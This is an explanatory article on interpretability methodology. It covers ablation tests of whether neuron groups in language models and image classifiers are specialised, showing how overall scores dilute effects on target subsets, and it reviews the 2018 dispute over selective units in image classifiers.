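# Testing whether groups of neurons in language models are specialised: ablation scored on target examples and on the whole task

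## What an ablation test of specialisation is

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. It contains a very large number of small numerical units called neurons, and researchers often suspect that some group of them has a particular job, such as making verbs agree with their subjects or handling Chinese. An ablation test checks this by switching the group off, running the model on the same examples again and measuring how much worse it does. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) notes a parallel with neuroscience, where researchers reason in much the same way from damage to a brain region.

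A group of neurons counts as specialised if ablating it, or switching it off, lowers the model's performance on one kind of example much more than on everything else. The result depends heavily on which examples the researcher scores, so two reasonable people can look at the same ablation and disagree about whether it had much effect.

### Neurons, activations and ablation

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). An attention block moves information between positions in the text, then a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. Both blocks add their output to a running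 sum called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

The neurons sit in the middle of the feed-forward block. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) gives the standard formula, here in simplified notation:

$$\text{output} = \text{act}(x W_1)\, W_2$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers that arrives at one position. The matrix $W_1$ turns it into a longer list, act applies a nonlinear function to each entry of that list separately, and $W_2$ turns the result back into a list of the original length. Neuron $j$ is entry $j$ of the longer list. Column $j$ of $W_1$ determines what the neuron responds to, and row $j$ of $W_2$ determines what it adds to the running sum. The neuron's activation is the value of its entry, a single number that is recomputed at every token.

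Many newer models use a gated version of the block, in which each entry is the product of two terms and can be strongly negative or strongly positive. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024), by Ferrando and Costa-jussà, describes a neuron of this kind in one of Google's Gemma models. Its activation is negative after a singular subject and positive after a plural one, and in each case this makes the matching verb forms more probable.

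To ablate a neuron is to replace its activation with a value that carries no information about the current input, usually zero or the neuron's average over many texts. Everything else in the network computes as before. The groups that researchers ablate are small next to the whole. The model in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) has 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, or 458,752 in all, whereas Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 to account for nearly all of another model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement. (Some studies ablate entries of the residual stream instead and call them "units". Those are not neurons in the sense used here.)

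### How to score a model

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of examples that the model gets right. For grammar, researchers usually compute it on minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one respect. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, use pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". The model gets a pair right only if it gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after the first and a lower one after the second. Early in training, their models preferred the singular verb every time and scored below 2% under this rule, whereas counting each sentence separately would have given them about 50%.

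Accuracy measures only whether the model ranked the right answer first, while loss also reflects how much probability the model gave it. The loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and researchers average it over a text. With natural logarithms, loss is measured in nats, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats and a probability of 1 gives zero. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the mean loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports its ablations as changes in perplexity.

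The loss scale is logarithmic, so an increase of a few nats means a large drop in probability. In one example from *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026), ablating neurons selected for Chinese raised the loss on a Chinese sentence by 10.7 nats, which corresponds to a probability about 44,000 times smaller. The same ablation raised the loss on an English sentence by 0.5 nats, which corresponds to a probability about 1.65 times smaller.

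Accuracy and loss can give different results. Suppose the correct word is "are", and an ablation lowers its probability from 0.6 to 0.4 while "is" stays at 0.3. Accuracy doesn't change, because "are" is still more probable than "is", but the loss rises by 0.41 nats.

### One test from start to finish

Take an invented case. A researcher suspects that 40 neurons in some model serve subject-verb agreement.

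To test the proposal, the researcher collects minimal pairs like the one about the key and the cabinet, and uses some to find the neurons and the rest to test them. If the same pairs were used for both, the search could pick out neurons that only fit quirks of those sentences, and the test would make them look more specialised than they are. Yao and colleagues used 400 pairs for the search and 192 others for the test.

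The next step is to search for candidate neurons. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, recorded how strongly each unit responded to grammatical and to ungrammatical sentences and kept the 1% with the largest difference. Yao and colleagues instead multiplied each neuron's activation by an estimate of how much the verb prediction would shift if that activation changed slightly. Both methods produce a list of candidates. Yao and colleagues treat theirs as hypotheses until an intervention confirms them.

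The researcher scores the model on the test half, sets the 40 activations to zero, and scores it again. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 65%, but only to 94% when the researcher instead ablates 40 neurons picked at random. Removing any 40 neurons might do some harm, so only the harm beyond that caused by the random ablation is evidence for the proposal.

Real results are usually less tidy. Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran this procedure on residual-stream units for 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. Ablating the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.61 points on average, against 1.68 for random units, but the drop from ablating selected units ranged from 0.76 points in one model to 20.91 in another. Yao and colleagues ablated 18 neurons and one attention head in a model with a billion parameters, and measured the gap in log probability between the right verb and the wrong one. The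 gap shrank by 78%, from 3.48 to 0.76, which means the right verb went from typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one to about twice as probable. Because the right verb was still more probable on average, accuracy alone could have made the ablation look much milder.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that a neuron group "is for" agreement may mean four things. The group may be more active on agreement sentences than on others (activation preference). The model may need the group for agreement sentences (necessity). The model may need the group more for agreement sentences than for others (selective necessity). Or the group may be enough to handle agreement by itself (sufficiency).

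Activation preference is the easiest to establish, since it takes only a recording, but it doesn't guarantee any of the others. Wu and colleagues observe that a unit can fire strongly for a language without the model's loss depending on it. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) gives an example from a Llama 2 model that scored 37.2% on a Vietnamese reading test. Switching off neurons that an earlier method had picked for being active on Vietnamese raised the score slightly, to 38.3%. Switching off an equal number of random neurons lowered it to 36.0%. Switching off neurons picked for their contribution to the model's output lowered it to 22.3%, which is no better than guessing on a test with four options.

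Ablation tests whether the model needs a group of neurons. If the score on the relevant examples falls by clearly more than under a random ablation, the model was relying on the group as a whole, but it doesn't follow that it was relying on any single member. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Switching off all six changed the probability of the model's original first choice by 0.42 on average, from a mean of 0.57, whereas switching off six random neurons made almost no difference. But when they tested every subset of the six, with almost all the other feed-forward neurons in those layers switched off, losing any single member had little effect because the neurons largely duplicate one another.

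A small drop in performance is weak evidence that a group does nothing, because other parts of the model may compensate for the ablation or already carry the same information. McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer, a later one often made up for part of the damage, which they called the Hydra effect. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) tested a classifier that reads 9,216 internal values of the model BERT to tell machine-written text from human text. Ablating the several dozen most informative values lowered the classifier's performance by at most 0.11 percentage points for most of the text generators in the test, because thousands of others carried much the same information.

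Showing that a part of the model is selectively necessary for one task requires a comparison with other tasks, because the part may be critical for all of them. Li and Subramani (2026) stress this point in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, where they looked for the attention heads and feed-forward blocks behind each of six tasks. With one of their two search methods, the components they found were necessary but almost entirely unspecialised, since ablating a task's own components lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating those found for the other tasks. Sets of individual neurons were much more specialised by this measure. A comparison also makes Le and Li's Vietnamese result look less selective, because the ablation that lowered the Vietnamese test score by 14.9 points also lowered an English test score by 10.6.

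Ablating a group of neurons cannot show that the group is sufficient, as Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* To test sufficiency, Shilov and colleagues ran the experiment in reverse. They kept their six neurons, along with four that matter on a large share of all prompts, and ablated the rest of the 86,016 feed-forward neurons in the same six layers. The probability of the first choice changed by only 0.08. The six are therefore enough within those layers, although all the attention blocks and the feed-forward blocks of the other layers were still running. Yao and colleagues instead copied their small circuit's activations between the singular and plural sentences of a pair, in both directions. This produced 83% of the shift that changing the subject itself would have produced. Strong selectivity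 for a concept does not guarantee sufficiency either. When Wu and colleagues forced single, highly selective neurons to stay active, the model's text got worse and did not turn towards the concept.

Here, a group of neurons is specialised if the model needs it for certain examples but not for others. An ablation can test this, provided that the researcher scores other examples as well as those the group is supposed to help with.

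### Three drops

The examples that the neuron group should serve are the target examples. All the other examples in the test set are off-target. The performance lost after ablation is the target drop on the target examples, the off-target drop on the off-target examples, and the overall drop on the whole test set. (Where the score is loss or perplexity, lower is better, so a rise counts as a drop in performance.)

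Suppose the invented test set has 1,000 minimal pairs, 100 of them on subject-verb agreement and 900 on other points of grammar. Group A is the 40 neurons from before. Group B is another set of neurons in the same model.

| Accuracy on | Nothing ablated | Group A ablated | Group B ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 target pairs | 95% | 65% | 65% |
| 900 off-target pairs | 90% | 89% | 59% |
| All 1,000 pairs | 90.5% | 86.6% | 59.6% |

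The target drop is 30 points for both groups. A researcher who scored only agreement would call both groups agreement neurons, although ablating group B does just as much harm everywhere else. Real networks have parts like group B. Yao and colleagues, for example, left the first feed-forward block out of their analysis of the subject's position because ablating it there was "globally destructive". A researcher who scored only the whole test set would consider group A minor, although it is the specialised one, because its overall drop is 3.9 points, compared with 30.9 for group B.

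So the overall drop and the target drop can point to opposite conclusions about the same neurons. Neither of them alone shows specialisation.

The two scores can even move in opposite directions. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained small models to answer questions about who did what, when and where. They scored the answers by F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100%. In the largest model, ablating the neurons selected for time lowered F1 on time questions by 4.9 points but raised F1 on all questions together by 1.0. These numbers are fragile because they come from a single training run and the scores before ablation were only about 12% and 5%. The model also had a chance to adapt, since it was fine-tuned after the ablation. Griffiths and Musolesi attribute the overall gain to the time neurons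 having reduced performance on more common kinds of question, which count for more in the total.

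## How an overall score dilutes the effect on a subset

Ablating group A lowered the invented model's score by 30 points on agreement pairs but by only 3.9 points overall, because agreement pairs made up a tenth of the test set. The overall drop is a weighted average of the target drop and the off-target drop, and the weights depend on the researcher's choice of test examples, not on the neurons.

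### The weighted average

For each example $i$, let $d_i$ be the model's score before the ablation minus its score after (the other way round for loss). A test set of $N$ examples with target share $p$ has $pN$ target examples and $(1-p)N$ off-target ones. The overall drop is the sum of all the $d_i$ divided by $N$. Since the target drop is the average of $d_i$ over the target examples, those examples contribute $pN$ times the target drop to the sum. In the same way, the off-target examples contribute $(1-p)N$ times the off-target drop. Dividing by $N$ gives

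$$D_{\text{overall}} = p\,D_{\text{target}} + (1-p)\,D_{\text{off-target}}$$

For group A this is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9 points. The same step works for any number of subsets, as long as each example belongs to exactly one. If subset $k$ has share $p_k$ and drop $D_k$, then

$$D_{\text{overall}} = \sum_k p_k D_k$$

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, point out that when subsets are of equal size, the drop in overall accuracy is the average of the drops on each subset. One of their image classifiers sorts pictures into 365 kinds of place, with the same number of test pictures for each. If an ablation destroyed the network's ability to recognise one kind of place and did not affect the other 364, overall accuracy would fall by at most 1/365, or 0.27 percentage points.

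The formula applies to any score that is an average over examples, such as accuracy or mean loss. The weights change if the researcher reports drops as a percentage of the starting score. Suppose 10% of the test examples are target examples, and a model gets 20% of them right and 90% of the others. An ablation that halves accuracy on the target examples and leaves the others unchanged lowers overall accuracy from 83% to 82%, a relative drop of 1.2%. The target examples are 10% of the test set, but their weight is now 2.4%, which is their share of the model's correct answers before the ablation. An ablation can therefore remove an ability that is both rare and weak to begin with and barely change the overall score.

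### Four ways the overall drop can mislead

All the groups below are invented, and the drops are in points of accuracy. A negative drop is a gain.

| Neuron group | Target share | Target drop | Off-target drop | Overall drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4% | 30 | 0.5 | 1.68 |
| D | 50% | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| E | 2% | 60 | 0 | 1.2 |
| F | any | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| G | 10% | 18 | −2 | 0 |

Group C shows simple dilution. The target examples lose 30 points on average but make up only 4% of the task, so they add 0.04 × 30 = 1.2 points to the overall loss. The off-target examples lose 0.5 points on average and add 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.48. The overall loss is therefore only 1.68 points, and more than a quarter of it comes from off-target examples.

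Sorting groups by overall drop puts group D well ahead of group E, although ablating E removes most of an ability and ablating D only slightly weakens one. The order is reversed because D contributes to half the test set and E to only a fiftieth of it.

Groups D and F have the same overall drop, 3 points, but D is selective and F is not. This ambiguity is unavoidable, because the formula gives one equation for two unknowns. Knowing the target share doesn't help much. Rearranged for the target drop, the formula is

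$$D_{\text{target}} = \frac{D_{\text{overall}} - (1-p)\,D_{\text{off-target}}}{p}$$

Group C's overall drop is 1.68 points, and target examples make up 4% of the task. The target drop is therefore 42 points if the off-target drop is zero, 30 if it is 0.5, 18 if it is 1, and 1.68 if both drops are equal. An error of half a point in the off-target drop changes the calculated target drop by 12 points, so anyone who wants the target drop has to measure it directly.

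In group G, the loss and the gain cancel, since 0.1 × 18 and 0.9 × 2 are both 1.8. An overall drop of zero therefore doesn't show that an ablation did nothing. When Griffiths and Musolesi ablated the time neurons, the gain elsewhere outweighed the loss on time questions, so the overall score rose.

Gains and losses can also cancel between individual examples of the same kind, and splitting the test set into target and off-target examples will not reveal this. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) compares language models with compressed versions of themselves. Accuracy usually changed by 2% or less, while 5% or more of the answers could switch between right and wrong. *Prune, Don't Merge* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many parallel feed-forward blocks, or experts, in each layer and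 uses only a few of them for each token. Deleting a quarter of the experts changed 4.8% of the product-labelling examples from pass to fail and 3.8% from fail to pass, a net loss of 1.0 point. Only 78% of the model's labels stayed the same. The drop on target examples is also an average, so it is worth counting losses and gains separately before concluding that a small drop means little change.

### Recomputing a published figure

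Loss in nats can differ between subsets by far more than accuracy can, so an overall loss can dilute the effect on a subset more. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, switched off the 2% of Mistral-7B's neurons that were most selectively active on Chinese. Compared with switching off the same number of random neurons, this raised loss by 8.58 nats per token more on Chinese text and 0.013 more on English text.

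The Chinese and English test texts were separate, but the formula gives the rise in mean loss for any mixture of the two. If 1% of the tokens are Chinese, mean loss rises by 0.01 × 8.58 + 0.99 × 0.013 = 0.099 nats. That multiplies perplexity by $e^{0.099}$, or about 1.10.

| Chinese share of tokens | Rise in mean loss (nats) | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.013 | 1.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.022 | 1.02 |
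| 1% | 0.099 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.870 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 4.30 | 73 |
| 100% | 8.58 | about 5,300 |

Every row describes the same ablation of the same model. On the text with 1% Chinese, a perplexity of 20 would become about 22, which a researcher might put down to general wear from losing 2% of the neurons. At 0.1% Chinese, well over half of the small rise comes from the English tokens. (The comparison throughout is with the randomly ablated model, not the intact one, so these are not the full costs of the ablation.)

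Using random-neuron ablation as the baseline can itself produce cancellation. In Llama-3.2-3B, Armstrong and colleagues ablated the neurons selective for each of four domains in turn. On average, loss was 2.19 nats higher on the target domain, and 0.060 nats lower on the others, than after ablating random neurons. With those averages, the overall difference would be zero if the target domain made up about 2.7% of the examples, and negative if it made up less. The lower loss on the other domains means only that ablating the selected neurons harmed them slightly less than ablating random neurons did, so the ablated model needn't be better than the intact one at anything.

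### Weighting by token, by example or by category

The target share depends on whether the researcher counts passages or tokens. For example, a test set might have 10 target passages of 100 tokens each and 90 off-target passages of 500 tokens each. Suppose an ablation raises loss by 2 nats per token on every target passage and by 0.1 nats per token on every off-target passage.

| What counts equally | Target share | Overall rise in loss (nats) |
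|---|---|---|
| Each token | 2.2% | 0.14 |
| Each passage | 10% | 0.29 |
| Each of the two categories | 50% | 1.05 |

The overall rise differs more than sevenfold between the first row and the last, although the model's predictions are identical in all three. If a paper reports "mean loss" without naming the weights, readers cannot tell which row applies.

Ordinary perplexity weights every token equally, so each domain counts in proportion to its number of tokens. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built *Paloma*, a benchmark of 546 domains of English text and code, and warn that these proportions depend on how many tokens they chose to sample. They took about 100,000 tokens from most domains, a reasonable choice that makes text from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, count for much less in their benchmark than in the training data of most language models.

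Weighting every token equally also gives common words more influence on the overall score. In one analysis, Magnusson and colleagues added up the loss for each distinct string in the vocabulary of the model Pythia-7B and found that 5% of the strings accounted for roughly half of the total. The model predicts frequent strings better on average, but they occur so often that they still dominate the total. If a group of neurons helps predict rare names, for example, averaging over whole passages will dilute its effect even if every passage contains such names, because most of the tokens are not names. Scoring only the tokens in those names avoids this.

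Averaging by category, or macro-averaging, stops a large category from dominating the overall score, but the result depends on the researcher's arbitrary choice of how finely to divide the test set. Chinese has a weight of 50% if English is the only other category, but 10% if the researcher splits the English text into nine genres.

### Averaging perplexities

A researcher who wants one figure for several subsets can average their losses and convert the result to perplexity, or convert each loss first and average the perplexities. The two orders give different answers. Adding losses is the same as multiplying perplexities, so if the ablation multiplies perplexity by $r_{\text{target}}$ on the target and by $r_{\text{off-target}}$ elsewhere, it multiplies the perplexity of the whole text by

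$$r_{\text{overall}} = r_{\text{target}}^{\,p} \times r_{\text{off-target}}^{\,1-p}$$

The overall perplexity is a geometric mean of the individual perplexities, so it changes little when perplexity rises sharply on one small subset. The arithmetic mean of the same perplexities is never smaller and can be far larger.

Suppose Mistral-7B had a perplexity of 20 on both Chinese and English, and ablating its Chinese neurons raised this to about 106,000 on Chinese and 20.3 on English. If 1% of the test text is Chinese, averaging the losses gives an overall perplexity of 22, a 10% rise. Averaging the perplexities with the same weights gives about 1,085, a 54-fold rise.

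Averaging perplexities across subsets does not solve the problem of dilution, because the worst subset then largely determines the result. One model that Magnusson and colleagues trained only on filtered web text had a perplexity of 391,171 on scientific papers, one of seven domains in a collection. If the other six domains each had a perplexity of 15, the average would be about 56,000, which is far from the perplexity of any domain. Averaging the losses instead would give a perplexity of about 64. If the average perplexity later fell from 56,000 to 40,000, a researcher would learn something about the scientific papers and almost nothing about the other domains.

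### The loss of statistical power

Dilution also makes an effect harder to detect, because the overall drop is smaller than the target drop, while the random variation between examples may be just as large.

An ablation test scores the same examples twice. For comparisons of this kind Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a paired analysis, which takes the difference in score on each example and then averages the differences. If the differences have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average over $n$ independent examples has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. To detect a true average difference $\delta$, the test needs

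$$n = \frac{c\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

examples. The constant $c$ depends on how much risk of error the researcher accepts. It is about 7.85 for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

Now suppose that the off-target drop is zero and that the differences are equally noisy on all examples. A test on target examples alone has to detect $D_{\text{target}}$, so it needs $n_{\text{target}} = c\sigma^2/D_{\text{target}}^2$ of them. To find that many in the mixture, the researcher must draw $n_{\text{target}}/p$ examples and keep the target ones. A test on the overall score has to detect the diluted effect $p\,D_{\text{target}}$, so it needs

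$$n_{\text{overall}} = \frac{c\,\sigma^2}{p^2 D_{\text{target}}^2} = \frac{n_{\text{target}}}{p^2}$$

Dividing this by $n_{\text{target}}/p$ leaves $1/p$. The overall test needs $1/p$ times as many examples from the same mixture. (The exact figure is slightly higher, because mixing affected and unaffected examples adds a little variance of its own.)

With a target share of 4%, a target drop of 10 points and a standard deviation of 50 points, the target test needs about 196 target examples, which means drawing about 4,900 examples from the mixture. The overall test needs about 123,000 draws, or 25 times as many. The difference in computing time is even larger, because the target test runs the model only on the 196 target examples.

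The same problem arises in trials of drugs that help only patients with a certain biological marker. Antoniou, Kolamunnage-Dona and Jorgensen (2017), in *Biomarker-Guided Non-Adaptive Trial Designs in Phase II and Phase III*, report that if a share $k$ of patients has the marker and the drug does nothing for the rest, a trial that admits everyone must randomise about $1/k^2$ times as many patients as one that admits only those with the marker. The restricted trial also has to screen out patients without the marker, so if we count every patient examined, the trial that admits everyone needs only about $1/k$ times as many, just as with test examples.

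The factor of $1/p$ depends on the assumption of equal noise. If the ablation left every off-target example unchanged, those examples would add almost no noise. The variance of the differences over the whole test set would then be about $p\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma^2$, so one factor of $p$ would cancel and the overall test would need about as many draws as the target test. Accuracy can come close to this when the off-target examples are so easy that no answer changes, but loss rarely does, because a small disturbance shifts the probability of nearly every token. Personalization experiments on websites raise the same issue when they count users whom the change could not affect. According to *An Evaluation Framework for Personalization Strategy Experiment Designs* (2020), including such users always makes the experiment worse if it already has enough power, but could help an underpowered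 experiment if their responses vary little.

The other assumption was an off-target drop of zero. If the off-target drop is a fraction $r$ of the target drop, the overall effect is $p + (1-p)r$ times the target drop, and the factor $1/p$ becomes

$$\frac{p}{\left[\,p + (1-p)\,r\,\right]^2}$$

For group C, the score drops by 30 points on target examples and 0.5 points on the others, so the overall test needs a task set about 13 times as large as the target test does, instead of 25 times. The two tests are equally sensitive when $r$, the drop on other examples divided by the drop on target examples, equals $\sqrt{p}/(1+\sqrt{p})$, which is one sixth for a target share $p$ of 4%. Above that value, the overall test is more sensitive because it uses all the examples and the damage is widespread enough to show in them. But most of what it detects is then general damage, which is not evidence that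 the group is specialised.

These counts assume independent examples. Miller shows that when questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage, the true standard error can be more than three times the naive one. The required $n$ grows with the square of the standard error, so tripling the standard error means nine times as many examples are needed. Minimal pairs that share a template, or translations of a single question, raise the same concern. The sample size for a complete test also has to allow for the comparison between target and off-target examples.

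### Which score suits which question

The overall drop measures how much an ablation lowers the score on a particular mixture of inputs. That is the right quantity for pruning, where engineers permanently delete parts of a model to make it smaller or cheaper to run. If group E's target examples really are 2% of what users ask for, and all requests matter equally, then deleting E is a better choice than deleting D. The ranking that misled a researcher looking for specialised neurons is therefore correct for pruning. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* similarly concedes that accuracy alone might be enough to evaluate a compressed model if the benchmark closely matches the task the model will do.

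Rasymas and Kvedaras tested their pruned Qwen3-30B on writing short marketing texts for internet domain names, with another language model judging the results. The share of acceptable texts fell by 13.0 percentage points overall. It rose from 98.2% to 99.4% in English and fell from 92.6% to 76.6% in the other languages together. About one test example in six was in English. The overall drop is the average of the two changes, weighted by the number of examples, so apart from rounding it has to equal 5/6 × 16.0 − 1/6 × 1.2 = 13.1 points.

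For a company with half its requests in English, the same pruned model would lose only 7.4 points on average. At 93% English, the average loss would be zero, although the model would still fail customers using other languages far more often than before. The model's gain in English amounts to about four examples and may be chance. Rasymas and Kvedaras therefore advise testing every language, not only the mean.

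The drop in accuracy varied even more in a second pruning experiment. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, removed half the weights of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and tested it on questions in several languages. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English and by 21.3 in Swahili. On a fixed set of questions drawn equally from nine languages, it fell by 9.1 points. On a test set that was nine-tenths English and one-tenth Swahili, the drop would have been 3.1 points, and with those proportions reversed it would have been 19.3.

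The target drop measures how much the model's performance on one function depends on the ablated part. Adding more English questions to the test changes the overall drop but leaves the Swahili drop at 21.3 points, apart from sampling error. Likewise, in the Mistral example, the rise on Chinese is 8.58 nats whether Chinese makes up a thousandth of the text or half of it. A claim about what neurons do should therefore rest on the drops for separate subsets. Two laboratories with different test sets may agree on those drops even when their overall scores differ.

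The target drop is independent of the target share only while the composition of the target set stays the same. "Non-English" is a mixture of languages, and its drop will grow if a researcher replaces some of the French questions with questions in a language that the ablation damages more. The drop also depends on the task. In the marketing test, the prompt gave an opening phrase in English, and the pruned model often copied it without translating it. An English answer can't fail this way, so part of the difference between the languages comes from how the company wrote its prompt.

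Reporting the drop for each subset, along with its size, lets readers find both the effect on each subset and the effect on the whole task. An engineer can also calculate the overall drop for a particular product by using each subset's share of that product's inputs. The subset drops can't be worked out from an overall score alone.

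## The dispute over selective units in image classifiers

In 2018 two groups of researchers ablated single units in image classifiers and disagreed about the importance of units specialised for one class. A group at DeepMind measured the damage across the whole test set and suggested that these units might be unnecessary or even harmful. A group from MIT and Harvard measured it separately for each class and concluded that the specialised units were crucial.

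An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "bedroom" or "waterfall". Most of the classifiers in this dispute are convolutional networks, in which each layer slides small filters over the image. Each filter produces a grid of values, called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. A "unit" here means one whole feature map, or a single neuron in a network without filters. Ablating a unit sets all its values to zero.

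### A selectivity index that did not predict damage

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, borrowed a measure of selectivity from neuroscience. For each unit they computed the average activation on every class of test images. They called the highest of these averages $\mu_{\max}$ and the mean over all the other classes $\mu_{-\max}$, and defined

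$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

The index is 0 for a unit that is equally active on every class and 1 for a unit that is active on only one. A unit with an average activation of 3 on cats and 0.5 on everything else scores 2.5/3.5, or 0.71.

This measures activation preference and ignores scale. A unit with averages of 0.003 and 0.0005 also scores 0.71, although removing it may change very little. A unit can also score high while responding to more than one class. With 365 classes, a unit that is equally active on ten and silent on the rest scores 0.95.

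Morcos and colleagues then ablated units one at a time in three networks, which classified handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10), and photographs from 1,000 classes (ImageNet). They measured how each ablation affected the loss over the whole test set, and compared the ranking of units by damage with the ranking by selectivity. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that removing the more selective of any two units always did more damage, and −1 that it always did less.

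The correlation was 0.095 for the digit network and −0.428 for the CIFAR-10 network. Nearly all the negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network came from its early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalisation, a standard training technique that rescales activations and usually helps performance, made units less selective. They inferred that highly selective units "may actually be harmful" and that studying such units to understand networks may mislead researchers. They added that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as shapes or textures, and that the question needed more work. In a blunter public version, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote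 that "cat neurons" were no more important than neurons with confusing activity. They counted a neuron as very important if deleting it substantially lowered the network's performance.

The correlations are not enough to support the suggestion that selective units are harmful. Selective units may all be useful even if removing them lowers performance no more than removing other units does. Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, found slight overall improvements after deleting a selective unit, but their networks performed better with both selective and unselective units than with only one kind. They explicitly declined to conclude that selective units have no use.

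### The same kind of ablation, scored by class

Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to recognise 365 kinds of scene. One unit in conv5, the last convolutional layer, is most active on beds. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

The test set had 200 images of each class, or 73,000 in all, so the percentages convert easily into images.

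| Test images | Correct answers lost (net) | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Youth hostel (200) | 46 | 23 points |
| Bedroom (200) | 30 | 15 points |
| The other 363 classes (72,600) | about 70 | about 0.1 points |
| All 365 classes (73,000) | about 146 | 0.2 points |

Two classes that make up about half a percent of the test set therefore account for about half of the overall drop. (The published accuracies are rounded to one decimal place, so the true share could be anything from about a third to all of it.)

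Other units behaved like the bed unit. For each unit, Zhou and colleagues reported the largest class drop, which is the largest fall in accuracy on any of the 365 classes when the unit is removed. In conv5, the highest value was 50 points, and more than half of the units had a value above 10 points. Yet removing no single unit in the layers they examined lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

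A maximum over hundreds of noisy numbers tends to be too high, so part of each unit's largest class drop is probably due to chance. Zhou and colleagues ran a control that partly addresses this problem. They applied a random rotation to the layer's activations, which turns each unit into a mixture of all of them, then zeroed one mixture at a time and reversed the rotation. The largest class drops were smaller than for real units, even though they took the maximum over the same classes in both cases.

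They then repeated the comparison with selectivity, using the same units and ablations for both measures of damage. Ablating the more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, much as Morcos and colleagues had found, but caused a larger accuracy drop in the worst-affected class.

The direction can reverse depending on whether the drop is measured over all classes or on the worst-affected class. For example, ablating a selective unit might lower accuracy by 20 points on each of two classes out of 365 and leave the rest unchanged, while ablating an unselective unit might lower it by half a point on every class. The selective unit would then have the smaller overall drop (0.11 points against 0.5) but the larger maximum class drop (20 points against 0.5).

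Selectivity less reliably predicted which class would lose the most accuracy. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict each unit's most damaged class from its selectivity for every class. On networks it had not been trained on, the classifier was right only 38% of the time, though this is far better than guessing among 365 classes.

### Removing several units at once

To see how units work together, Zhou and colleagues picked a class and removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal lowered accuracy on that class most. Averaged over all classes, removing five units this way lowered accuracy on the chosen class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made a negligible difference.

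The gap is large, but the comparison is slightly biased against the random units, because Zhou and colleagues don't describe using separate images for the search and the test.

Some of the same researchers fixed this in a follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020). They used VGG-16, a larger network trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. They ranked the 512 units of its last convolutional layer on training images and scored the ablations on other images. They also used a different class score, which measured how well the network could tell one class from all the others on a balanced test where guessing gives 50%.

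| Units removed | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Bau and colleagues found that removing 20 units from an image classifier almost eliminated its ability to recognise ski resorts but barely affected its overall accuracy. Removing the other 492 units almost eliminated overall accuracy but barely affected recognition of ski resorts. When they repeated the 20-unit ablation for every class, the class score fell to 53.0% on average.

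The four most important units for classifying ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, all of which also appear in other scenes. The units seem to specialise in objects, and each class depends on a combination of units. Morcos and colleagues had said they did not measure this kind of feature selectivity.

### When an ablation improves a class

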